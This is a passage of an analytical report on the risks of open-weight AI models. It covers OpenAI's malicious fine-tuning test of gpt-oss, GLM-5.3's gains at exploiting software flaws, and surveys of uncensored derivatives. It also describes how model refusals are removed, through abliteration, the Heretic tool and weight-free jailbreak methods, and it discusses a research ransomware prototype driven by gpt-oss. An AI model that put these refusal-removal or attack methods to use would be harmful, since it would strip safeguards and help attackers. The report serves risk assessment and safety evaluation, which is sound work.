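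The start-up in this example need not mean any harm. Once it publishes its weights, though, an attacker with very little money can begin from the improved model. Call the start-up's retraining $b$, and let $A$ again be all the modifications that OpenAI's attacker could make. OpenAI tried to show that $C(m) < T$ for every $m$ in $A$. The attacker can now reach

$$\max_{m \in A} C(m \circ b),$$

where $m \circ b$ means applying $m$ to the model the start-up has already retrained. OpenAI's experiment puts no limit on this quantity. Even abliteration would be enough if the start-up had already supplied the skill and the refusals were the only remaining obstacle.

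OpenAI is arguably responsible even for a model that somebody else spent millions improving, because its framework covers what may happen to the weights after release, and a legitimate company with a budget is at least as likely to improve them as a criminal is. But a company with that much money could start from another open model, so OpenAI's decision might make little difference to what that company eventually releases.

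### Which way the admitted limits push

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment, several of which probably made the fine-tuned model less capable than it could have been.

The training sets were small and incomplete. For cybersecurity, the team had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A model trained only on puzzles may not learn to find such flaws in real software. More varied data would probably have raised the scores, though the experiment gives no way to estimate by how much.

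The model also had only basic tools, either a terminal or a browser. The paper cites other researchers who got better results from systems that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to separate agents. Such a system might have helped gpt-oss in particular, because the model often failed by wasting time or abandoning a promising approach. A hobbyist could make this kind of improvement too, because it doesn't require training the model.

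The team found that some ways of using more computing power achieve little. In biology, they had the model answer each multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer. Sampling more answers didn't improve the score. That makes sense if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, since it will tend to give the same wrong answer each time.

The team also never restored the biology documents that had been filtered out. The researchers acknowledge that doing so could increase harmful abilities more than reinforcement learning did, because many of those abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Their comparison with o4-mini doesn't test this, since it didn't involve those documents.

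In other ways OpenAI was better placed than almost any real attacker. It had the browsing data it had used to train its Deep Research product, biology questions it had written with Gryphon Scientific, and the reinforcement-learning system behind its reasoning models. A criminal group with the same budget would have to build or find substitutes. So the experiment may have underestimated the best possible attack while overestimating what most attackers with a few million dollars could do.

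The comparison with other open models is biased against gpt-oss because only gpt-oss got the extra training. The team tested Perplexity Deep Research, apparently a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing, as a rough guide to what an open model could do with better tools. This only partly corrects the bias.

OpenAI's claim about marginal risk, that gpt-oss adds little to what was already available, is better supported than its claim about absolute risk, that gpt-oss stays below High. The unequal training makes the marginal claim look weaker than it should, while most of the admitted limits make the absolute claim look stronger than it should.

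Some of the scores have confidence intervals several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so the 3-point cybersecurity gap between gpt-oss and o3 is not firmly established. The team also compared models only by their scores. If gpt-oss is easier to run or retrain than another open model with the same score, it may be more useful to an attacker than the comparison suggests.

### GLM-5.3 and what more training can do

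OpenAI's cyber training added very little, but further training can do a lot for some finished models, as GLM-5.3 showed a year later.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training". The researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, describes the change as substantially extended post-training. The two models are therefore close to a natural experiment on how much capability further training can add. These are Z.ai's own results, with Kimi K3, a larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for comparison:

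| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| Exploiting flaws (ExploitGym, 6 hours) | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 70 of 869 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Using tools (Toolathlon) | 59.9% | 73.0% | 76.5% |

Exploiting a flaw in a program means turning it into a working attack, which is usually harder than finding the flaw. GLM-5.3 was modestly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws and did more than twice as well on both tests of exploiting them. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found a similar increase, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), so the evidence for the gain doesn't come only from Z.ai.

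Z.ai calls this capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but did not intend such a large improvement at exploiting them.

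The gains could also have come from better general skills. GLM-5.3 improved by more than 20 points on DeepSWE, and OpenAI had blamed most of gpt-oss's failures on general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. A model that learns to keep working on long programming tasks may well get better at long hacking tasks too.

But Kimi K3, which matches or slightly beats GLM-5.3 on the software and tool tests, is far behind it at exploiting flaws. If general skill alone explained GLM-5.3's success at this, Kimi K3 should have done about as well. GLM-5.3 most likely needed both general skill and security practice, although the two models differ in too many ways to be certain.

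OpenAI's experiment used only 264 puzzles for the security practice. Z.ai applied its training recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. It needed more workspaces than its developers could build, so AI agents built many of them, and a separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable. Some of the coding tasks were more like long engineering jobs than tidy puzzles. Wallace and colleagues said they lacked this sort of data.

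### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. It concludes that the model could build complete cyber exploits autonomously and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards".

Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. In a separate test, on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did.

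Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, the browser test. The figures differ so much because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, one attempt at a time, while Z.ai also gave credit for partial progress.

A 12% success rate understates the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the 12% may average some flaws that GLM-5.3 exploits fairly reliably with others that it never exploits.

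Anthropic separately tested whether GLM-5.3 would attack in simulated scenarios where it would normally refuse. Vonk reports that two methods that leave the weights unchanged got it to comply 64% and 92% of the time. After abliteration, it complied in all 50 trials. Abliteration cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time, and the company estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

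The 12% and the 100% measure different things. Z.ai's training gave the model the ability to build exploits, and Anthropic's edit made it willing to use that ability. The abliterated copy probably has both, but the check Vonk describes, which was done after the edit, used science questions. Young's tests on Gemma 4 show that an edit can damage coding while knowledge scores hold up. A direct test would give the abliterated copy the same browser exploit tasks.

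Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But Anthropic's main finding about capability is hard to dismiss on those grounds. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded from an open model. gpt-oss completed none in OpenAI's tests, which used different and perhaps easier networks.

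It is less clear how much harm has followed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights became public, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but it is not very strong, because people can run an open model in private and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

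### From a laboratory to a hobbyist

GLM-5.3 shows that a company can add a great deal of hacking skill to a finished model, but not that a hobbyist can do the same to gpt-oss or Gemma.

Z.ai started from a much stronger model than OpenAI did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was already about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February 2026. Even after fine-tuning, OpenAI's gpt-oss was slightly behind o3, a model from 2025.

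The starting point matters because reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that succeed. A model can learn from succeeding at a task one time in twenty, but if it never succeeds, it first needs easier versions of the task or examples to imitate. Because gpt-oss never succeeded on OpenAI's emulated networks, the same training that doubled GLM-5.2's score might have done much less for gpt-oss.

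GLM-5.3 is also much larger, with 753 billion parameters, more than six times as many as gpt-oss-120b and about 24 times as many as the largest Gemma 4. A smaller model is cheaper for a hobbyist to retrain, but it may also have less room to improve. We can't tell how the gains depend on size from two models of the same size and family.

The training environments are perhaps the hardest part to copy. Most people who publish uncensored models need only a collection of requests and a tool such as Heretic. A hobbyist repeating Z.ai's work would need thousands of realistic tasks, a reliable way to score them, and enough computing power to train the model on them. Z.ai also had engineers who knew exactly how the company had trained GLM-5.2.

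This obstacle may shrink because others can use AI agents to build environments, as Z.ai did for many of its own. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested that developers would need new methods, such as ways to stop people from tuning a model for particular tasks.

The case of GLM-5.3 suggests that OpenAI's estimate of gpt-oss's cyber capability was too low for an attacker who could train on Z.ai's scale, but it doesn't show that such an attacker could have brought gpt-oss to High. The model was far from that level, having completed none of five emulated networks, and an attacker able to close the gap could start with a better model.

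The concern is greater for Gemma 4 because Google has published no malicious fine-tuning results of its own. Before GLM-5.3, Google could have cited OpenAI's experiment as evidence that the possible gain was small, but that argument is now much weaker.

GLM-5.3 provides less evidence about biology. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so a model can practise thousands of times and learn from the results. Checking a laboratory procedure requires doing the experiment. As a substitute, OpenAI had o3 insert mistakes into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts. A biology start-up with its own laboratory data might do better, which is one reason METR's example deserves attention.

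### Telling a trained derivative from an unlocked one

Suppose someone publishes a version of gpt-oss or Gemma for security work, and it scores well above the original on a hacking test. The maker may have taught it something, or it may simply have stopped refusing. One needs a third model to tell, a copy with the refusals removed and nothing else changed. If all three take the same test with the same tools, then

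$$S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{original}} = (S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{original}}) + (S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{free}}),$$

where $S_{\text{free}}$ is the score of the refusal-free copy. The difference $S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{original}}$ is the gain from lost refusals, and $S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{free}}$ is roughly the gain in skill.

The models being compared need the same tools because tools can also raise scores, as browsing did in OpenAI's biology experiment. If only the trained model had a browser, a tester would mistake the browser's contribution for an effect of the training.

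David and Gervais's study of small Qwen2.5 models includes all three scores for legitimate security tasks. Of the total gain of 0.41, about 0.04 came from lost refusals and about 0.37 from training.

This is a far larger gain than OpenAI got from its cyber training, but the tasks were shorter and the models started out weak, with plenty of room for improvement. Teaching a small model to repair vulnerable code is much easier than teaching a good one to break into a network. Still, the result shows that modest training can give useful security skills to a model that anyone can run, so OpenAI's small gains don't mean that every security fine-tune will fail.

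There is no refusal-free score for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.2 solved 77% of the CyberGym tasks, so it can't have been refusing most security work of that kind. GLM-5.3's doubled score on the exploitation tests is therefore probably due mostly to greater skill, not fewer refusals.

The GLM-5.3 derivative that its makers advertised for offensive use is a harder case, because Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 to be good at hacking. Anyone who abliterated GLM-5.3 would get a model with that skill. To show that their own work added anything, the derivative's makers would need a model that hacks better than an ordinary abliterated copy.

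This question does not arise for the abliterated gpt-oss-120b or the *Dark-Pane* copy of Gemma 4, because neither maker claims to have taught its model anything about security or biology.

By contrast, Google trained CellGemma and MedGemma 2 to add skills, not to remove refusals. Predicting how a cell responds to a drug is very different from making a pathogen, but the warning by Wallace and colleagues about benign scientific training applies to such models. One could check whether CellGemma's specialised training added dangerous skills by removing the refusals from both Gemma 4 and CellGemma and giving them the same biology risk tests. Equal scores would mean the training had added nothing that those tests measure.

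It is not known whether any public fine-tune of gpt-oss has gone beyond OpenAI's worst case, and a high score in a maker's announcement would not be enough to show that one has. A fair comparison on hacking challenges would have to allow 12 attempts at each, as OpenAI did. Many of the challenges also have solutions online. OpenAI found no sign that its model had used its browser to cheat, but a hobbyist who collects training data from sites with solutions could end up with a model that has memorised the answers. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it would do against a system nobody has written about.

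## Who makes, copies and uses the derivatives

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) infers from account names that most publishers of uncensored models are individuals or small teams. The publishers don't much resemble the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined. Together they have published thousands of models, and other people have made thousands of copies of those models.

### How many there are

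The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories, the folders that hold each model's files, using 55 terms associated with uncensored models, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and GPT-5 classified about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies.

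No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs didn't estimate how often it was wrong. The survey also missed private repositories and other websites, such as China's ModelScope. The totals could therefore be too high or too low, though it would take many mistakes to change the finding that copies outnumber originals by more than two to one.

Models from Western developers make up 57% of the uncensored models in the survey. Gemma makes up 17% of the Western models whose base model 10a Labs could identify, so roughly one uncensored model in ten is a Gemma derivative. gpt-oss belongs to the 16% of the Western group that isn't Llama, Gemma or Mistral, so its share of all uncensored models can't be much above 9%. It is probably far lower, because that 16% includes many other families and gpt-oss came out only seven months before the survey ended.

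Gemma's share of the uncensored repositories in Sokhansanj's data rose from 4.2% before March 2025 to 11.9% afterwards. Sokhansanj suggests that makers like being able to choose from several sizes to suit their hardware. A simpler explanation may be that Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025.

Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories by September 2025, more than twice the number of originals that 10a Labs found six months later, mainly because Sokhansanj also counted copies. The search terms were also broader and included "roleplay", so some of the results may be storytelling models whose makers never changed how the models refuse requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid relying on labels by training a program to find models similar to a small set of known uncensored ones. According to 10a Labs, they identified 11,000.

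Sokhansanj also tested whether such models work as labeled, giving 20 modified models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe prompts on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, counting partial answers as compliance. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier preprint.) Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased content changed least.

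Sokhansanj picked the 20 models partly for being large and recent, so the 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. The comparison between families also leaves out Gemma and gpt-oss. The 80% figure suggests that "uncensored" is an exaggeration for many of these models, since they failed to answer about one request in five.

Most derivatives are small. 10a Labs found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. Even gpt-oss-20b is well above that range, so the typical uncensored model is probably much weaker than the one OpenAI tested before release.

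### What Heretic changed

In late 2025, Weidmann released Heretic, which reduced the process of uncensoring a model to a single command. Makers had published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month.

The timing strongly suggests that Heretic contributed to the increase. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. But Heretic doesn't seem to account for the whole increase. 10a Labs reports that it produced 54% of models in early 2026. If that share applies to the 338 models a month, Heretic accounted for about 183 and other methods for 155, which is still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of the 155 may be Heretic models whose makers didn't mention the tool, since a fifth of all the originals carry no information about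 how anyone made them. The 89 is also an average over almost two years, so the rate may already have been higher by the end of that period.

Most makers (61%) published only one model, while 22 accounts produced 31% of all the originals. Just under half of the people who used the tool Heretic stopped after one model, compared with about 70% of those who fine-tuned. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055 after Heretic appeared, which gives some support to Schwartz's view that removing refusals no longer takes an expert.

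Not all the makers are hobbyists. Young published the edited models from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, including those based on Gemma-4-31B, but withheld the five based on Gemma-2-27B. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models, to make a version for it. Other people then made 73 copies of that version.

### Why copies outlast an original

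A new derivative is often too big for an ordinary computer, so other people download it, compress it so that it needs less memory, and upload the result under their own names. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay up and still work, because each one is a complete model. Some copies are also in the online library of Ollama, a program for running models at home, and Hugging Face can't delete anything there.

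10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but popular models get most of them. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, more than nine each on average. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some presumably had none. So deleting a popular derivative would achieve very little, though deleting an obscure one might well remove it from public view.

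The existence of the copies makes this a reasonable inference, but 10a Labs didn't track deleted originals to see how many remained available. Its main example is an account that had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, and disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey, along with its models. 10a Labs says these models persist in other copies but gives no figures. The disappearance could also be evidence that a website can remove many copies at once.

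Copying is much more concentrated than making. Three accounts, including the one that disappeared, published 52% of the compressed copies. If Hugging Face wanted to host fewer uncensored models, acting against a few large copiers would be more effective than pursuing a thousand makers. But new copiers could replace the large ones, since much of the copying is automated.

### Downloads and users

*gpt-oss-abliterated* had 139,400 downloads on Ollama by mid-June 2026, counting its versions of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together. Its maker, the same one whose 192 originals led to 1,800 copies, describes it as "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation".

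Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million Hugging Face downloads across all uncensored models by September 2025. Five accounts supplied about 61% of those downloads. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

These figures don't measure how many people use the models, and Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different users downloaded each one. Someone who rents a computer by the hour may download the same model every time and be counted dozens of times. Someone who hosts a model for others might download it once and serve thousands of people who aren't counted. Such hosting seems to have been rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models. Venice.ai and the company Abliteration now sell this kind of hosting.

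Download counts can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with demand for the model. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and installed software for stealing passwords and other data. As HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes, it showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Either a great many people had fetched the wrong file or someone had inflated the counter. (The case is also a warning to anyone who downloads a derivative from an account they know nothing about.)

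It is unclear whether people prefer compressed or uncompressed models. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models received only 10.1% of downloads, but this is probably much too low, because Sokhansanj identified compressed models by their repository labels and treated unlabelled ones as uncompressed. Sokhansanj also credits a single account with 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. The 10.1% figure would otherwise count against 10a Labs' argument that compression is what makes a derivative usable.

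### What people build with them

Software is somewhat better evidence of use than a download count, because its developer usually explains what it is for. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each, and 92 applications are for sexual roleplay or storytelling.

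10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as "explicitly malicious", a label it applied to software designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, and to software for producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last part of that definition is broad, which affects the total. Even if all 257 cybersecurity tools and all nine dedicated malware generators were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must have been something else.

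10a Labs called the other 75% "ambiguous", meaning that they could serve good or bad purposes, and reported no harmless group. The study therefore doesn't show what share of these applications have an ordinary use, which we would need to know to test Weidmann's claim that most demand is legitimate.

The malicious label describes an application's apparent purpose. It doesn't show that the software works, that anyone has used it against a victim, or that the uncensored model helped. A tool for breaking into computers may also belong to someone whose job is to test their security. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* set a narrower standard, prohibiting direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm if the material has no dual-use purpose. An application could therefore meet 10a Labs' definition without breaking GitHub's rules.

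Most of the applications seem to have attracted little interest. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven. 10a Labs describes one person's pair of hacking tools as a coordinated suite. One had 201 stars and the other 25. Both used a Dolphin model based on Mixtral, which dates from 2023. Their author hadn't modified the model any further, and the malicious part was the instructions and software around it.

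Dolphin models power 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, since Ollama includes Dolphin in its library and a developer can install it with one command. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. If developers mostly choose whatever is easiest to install, the many new derivatives since then matter less than their number suggests, at least until some of them are as easy to install. It also means that many people building openly malicious software weren't using the most capable model available.

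### Recorded misuse

The best-documented case involving either family is a program that used gpt-oss and turned out to be an experiment. *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), which the security company ESET published in August 2025, within a month of the model's release, describes ransomware that had gpt-oss-20b write scripts and then ran them. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET named the program PromptLock. It had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, but hadn't seen the program in any real attack.

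The samples came from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate there, and several colleagues had built the program to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack by itself, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET added a note to its announcement saying that the prototype closely resembled PromptLock, which supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept.

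*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz et al., 2025) reports using gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It describes no change to their weights and no special jailbreak. The researchers' program gave the model one small task at a time, so it never received the whole plan, and most of the tasks looked like ordinary programming. The models refused a few tasks that an abliterated copy might have accepted.

The open weights mattered more than the removal of refusals. Raz and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because a provider would have blocked the requests or suspended their account, which nobody can do to a model on a private computer. The experiment also fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss never refused the company's hacking exercises. The original model's refusals offer little protection when each task looks innocent on its own, so removing the refusals adds little danger for such tasks.

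The prototype is weak evidence about harm because the researchers ran it on machines they had prepared themselves and assumed that the attacker had already gained access, which is often the difficult part.

The public evidence about how people use models that have actually lost their refusals is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, someone asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic.

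Refusals probably did matter in both cases, because a standard model might well have declined. But nobody has linked either case to gpt-oss or Gemma. The only evidence for the first is one person's boast, and the outcome of the second is unknown. The Financial Times and Alice got alarming answers from a modified Gemma 3, but they were testing it, so this doesn't count as misuse either.

### Hosting rules and licences

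Hugging Face's content policy, dated 10 April 2025, bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the archived text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or suspend the account that published it.

The maker of an abliterated model can say that they didn't design it for any of this. It would be harder to satisfy another rule, which says users must take steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals does roughly the opposite, but ConductAtlas lists this rule as a duty for Australian users, so it probably doesn't bind most makers.

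Stokel-Walker reports only one removal for offensive cyber use. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. In November, the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker under a name that didn't mention attacks, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. This suggests that a model's marketing strongly affects whether it is removed, but models by other makers also remained even though their descriptions advertised offensive uses. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the others. If the name was the reason, a maker could avoid removal by choosing a blander one.

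Gemma's licence used to offer another possible means of control. Google's terms for the earlier generations prohibited attempts to circumvent safety filters. A maker could argue that refusals trained into the weights aren't a filter, but advertising the model as uncensored would weaken that argument. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices from people who believe that content infringes their intellectual property, so Google may have been able to act against such copies.

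Gemma's restrictive terms don't seem to have deterred many people. By 10a Labs' figures, its survey included more than a thousand Gemma derivatives. All of them came from generations with those terms, because the survey was finished about a month before Google released Gemma 4.

The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss and Gemma 4 doesn't limit what people may use the models for. Anyone may publish a modified version, including an abliterated one, if they include the licence and say which files they changed. This permission is irrevocable, so neither OpenAI nor Google can withdraw it from a derivative it dislikes. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the models, and Hugging Face can still refuse to host a derivative.

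## How stronger open models changed the comparison

OpenAI judged gpt-oss against the open models available in August 2025. Developers have since published open models that are much better at hacking, so an uncensored gpt-oss now adds less to what attackers can already get. But open models as a whole now pose more risk, and some developers have begun to prepare for derivatives in new ways.

### Small steps past a threshold

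OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss on both absolute and marginal risk, but a model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Let $C_n$ be the capability of the $n$th in a series of open models, $\delta$ the largest improvement that counts as small, and $T$ the threshold. A marginal test requires

$$C_n - C_{n-1} \le \delta,$$

while an absolute test requires $C_n < T$.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some test of dangerous ability and the threshold is 68. Five developers then publish models one after another, scoring 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70. If a two-point gain counts as small, all five models pass the marginal test, although the fourth reaches the threshold and the fifth exceeds it.

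This can happen even if every developer is honest. Some of OpenAI's confidence intervals were several points wide, so a test could easily miss a two-point improvement, and each developer could report no significant difference from the previous model. The fifth developer could also point out that a 68-point model would still be available if it held its own back. That is a reasonable defence of one release, but if every developer relies on it, no model will be held back. Wallace and colleagues warned about this drift.

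Derivatives can make the crossing happen earlier. If retraining adds three points, someone can turn the third model, which scores 66, into one that scores 69. A developer that tested only the models as released would not see a problem until the fourth model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of how far the best open models trail closed ones in hacking. For each open model, it looked for a closed model with similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

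AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Only eight were at the hardest level, which called for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

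The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It is also unclear from the results whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

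AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did little to draw out their full ability. A derivative whose maker had put in that effort could be closer to the frontier.

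The risk from open models can grow even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same, because open models keep reaching the level closed models had a few months before. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, averaged 17 steps on the 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models, but the two agencies thought it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

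Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three newer networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open model at this level and says that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same. By then, closed models had improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into its hardest network in every completed run.

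Open models are also cheap to run. Each attempt at the 32-step network attack used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 on the network attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

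Refusals hardly interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few of the short tasks, and AISI got past this with a few retries. An abliterated copy would therefore have had little advantage.

### What gpt-oss and Gemma derivatives still add

AISI's published comparison doesn't include gpt-oss or Gemma 4, so their place in it is only a rough estimate. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model, including closed ones, scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, at the end of 2025. gpt-oss was slightly behind o3 even after OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, so it would almost certainly have scored 0% too. Kimi K3 has since solved some of the scenarios.

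Gemma 4 is harder to rank because Google published no hacking scores for it, and its science scores are a poor guide to whether it could hack its way through a network.

A gpt-oss derivative probably gives a capable attacker almost no extra help with hacking now, because the attacker could instead use GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro and remove whatever refusals those models have. The same is probably true of a Gemma 4 derivative, though there is less evidence for this.

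People with ordinary computers have fewer options. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes. Merely holding those weights in memory would take 20 of the 80 GB GPUs on which gpt-oss-120b needs only one. A compressed Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 GB. For a person with memory $m$, what a derivative adds is

$$\Delta(m) = C_d - \max_{s_j \le m} C_j,$$

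where $C_d$ is the derivative's capability and the maximum is over the other unrestricted models whose memory requirement $s_j$ is at most $m$. More memory can only raise the maximum, so $\Delta$ can only fall. It is clearly negative for a gpt-oss derivative if the user has a room full of GPUs and wants to hack something. On a good laptop, it could still be positive for a Gemma 4 derivative.

Gemma derivatives may add little to what users can already get, since other developers publish small models too. Someone has already published an abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the same size as the largest Gemma 4. Deleting every Gemma derivative would therefore probably send most of their users to a similar model from another family.

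Hosted services also make model size less important, and AISI's prices suggest that using a large model through a hosted service needn't cost much. Small derivatives are most useful to people who want privacy and can't afford to rent powerful machines.

A model's lag behind the frontier also matters less for easy tasks. The ransomware prototype from New York University needed only short scripts, which gpt-oss-20b could write. A better model might have made fewer mistakes, but for such a simple job the attacker would gain more from running the model unmonitored than from using one that scores higher on difficult tests.

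These comparisons are mostly about hacking, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss came closest to the High threshold in biology. Newer open models probably know more biology too, but nobody has compared them with gpt-oss derivatives on biology the way AISI compared models on hacking.

### Testing copies without refusals

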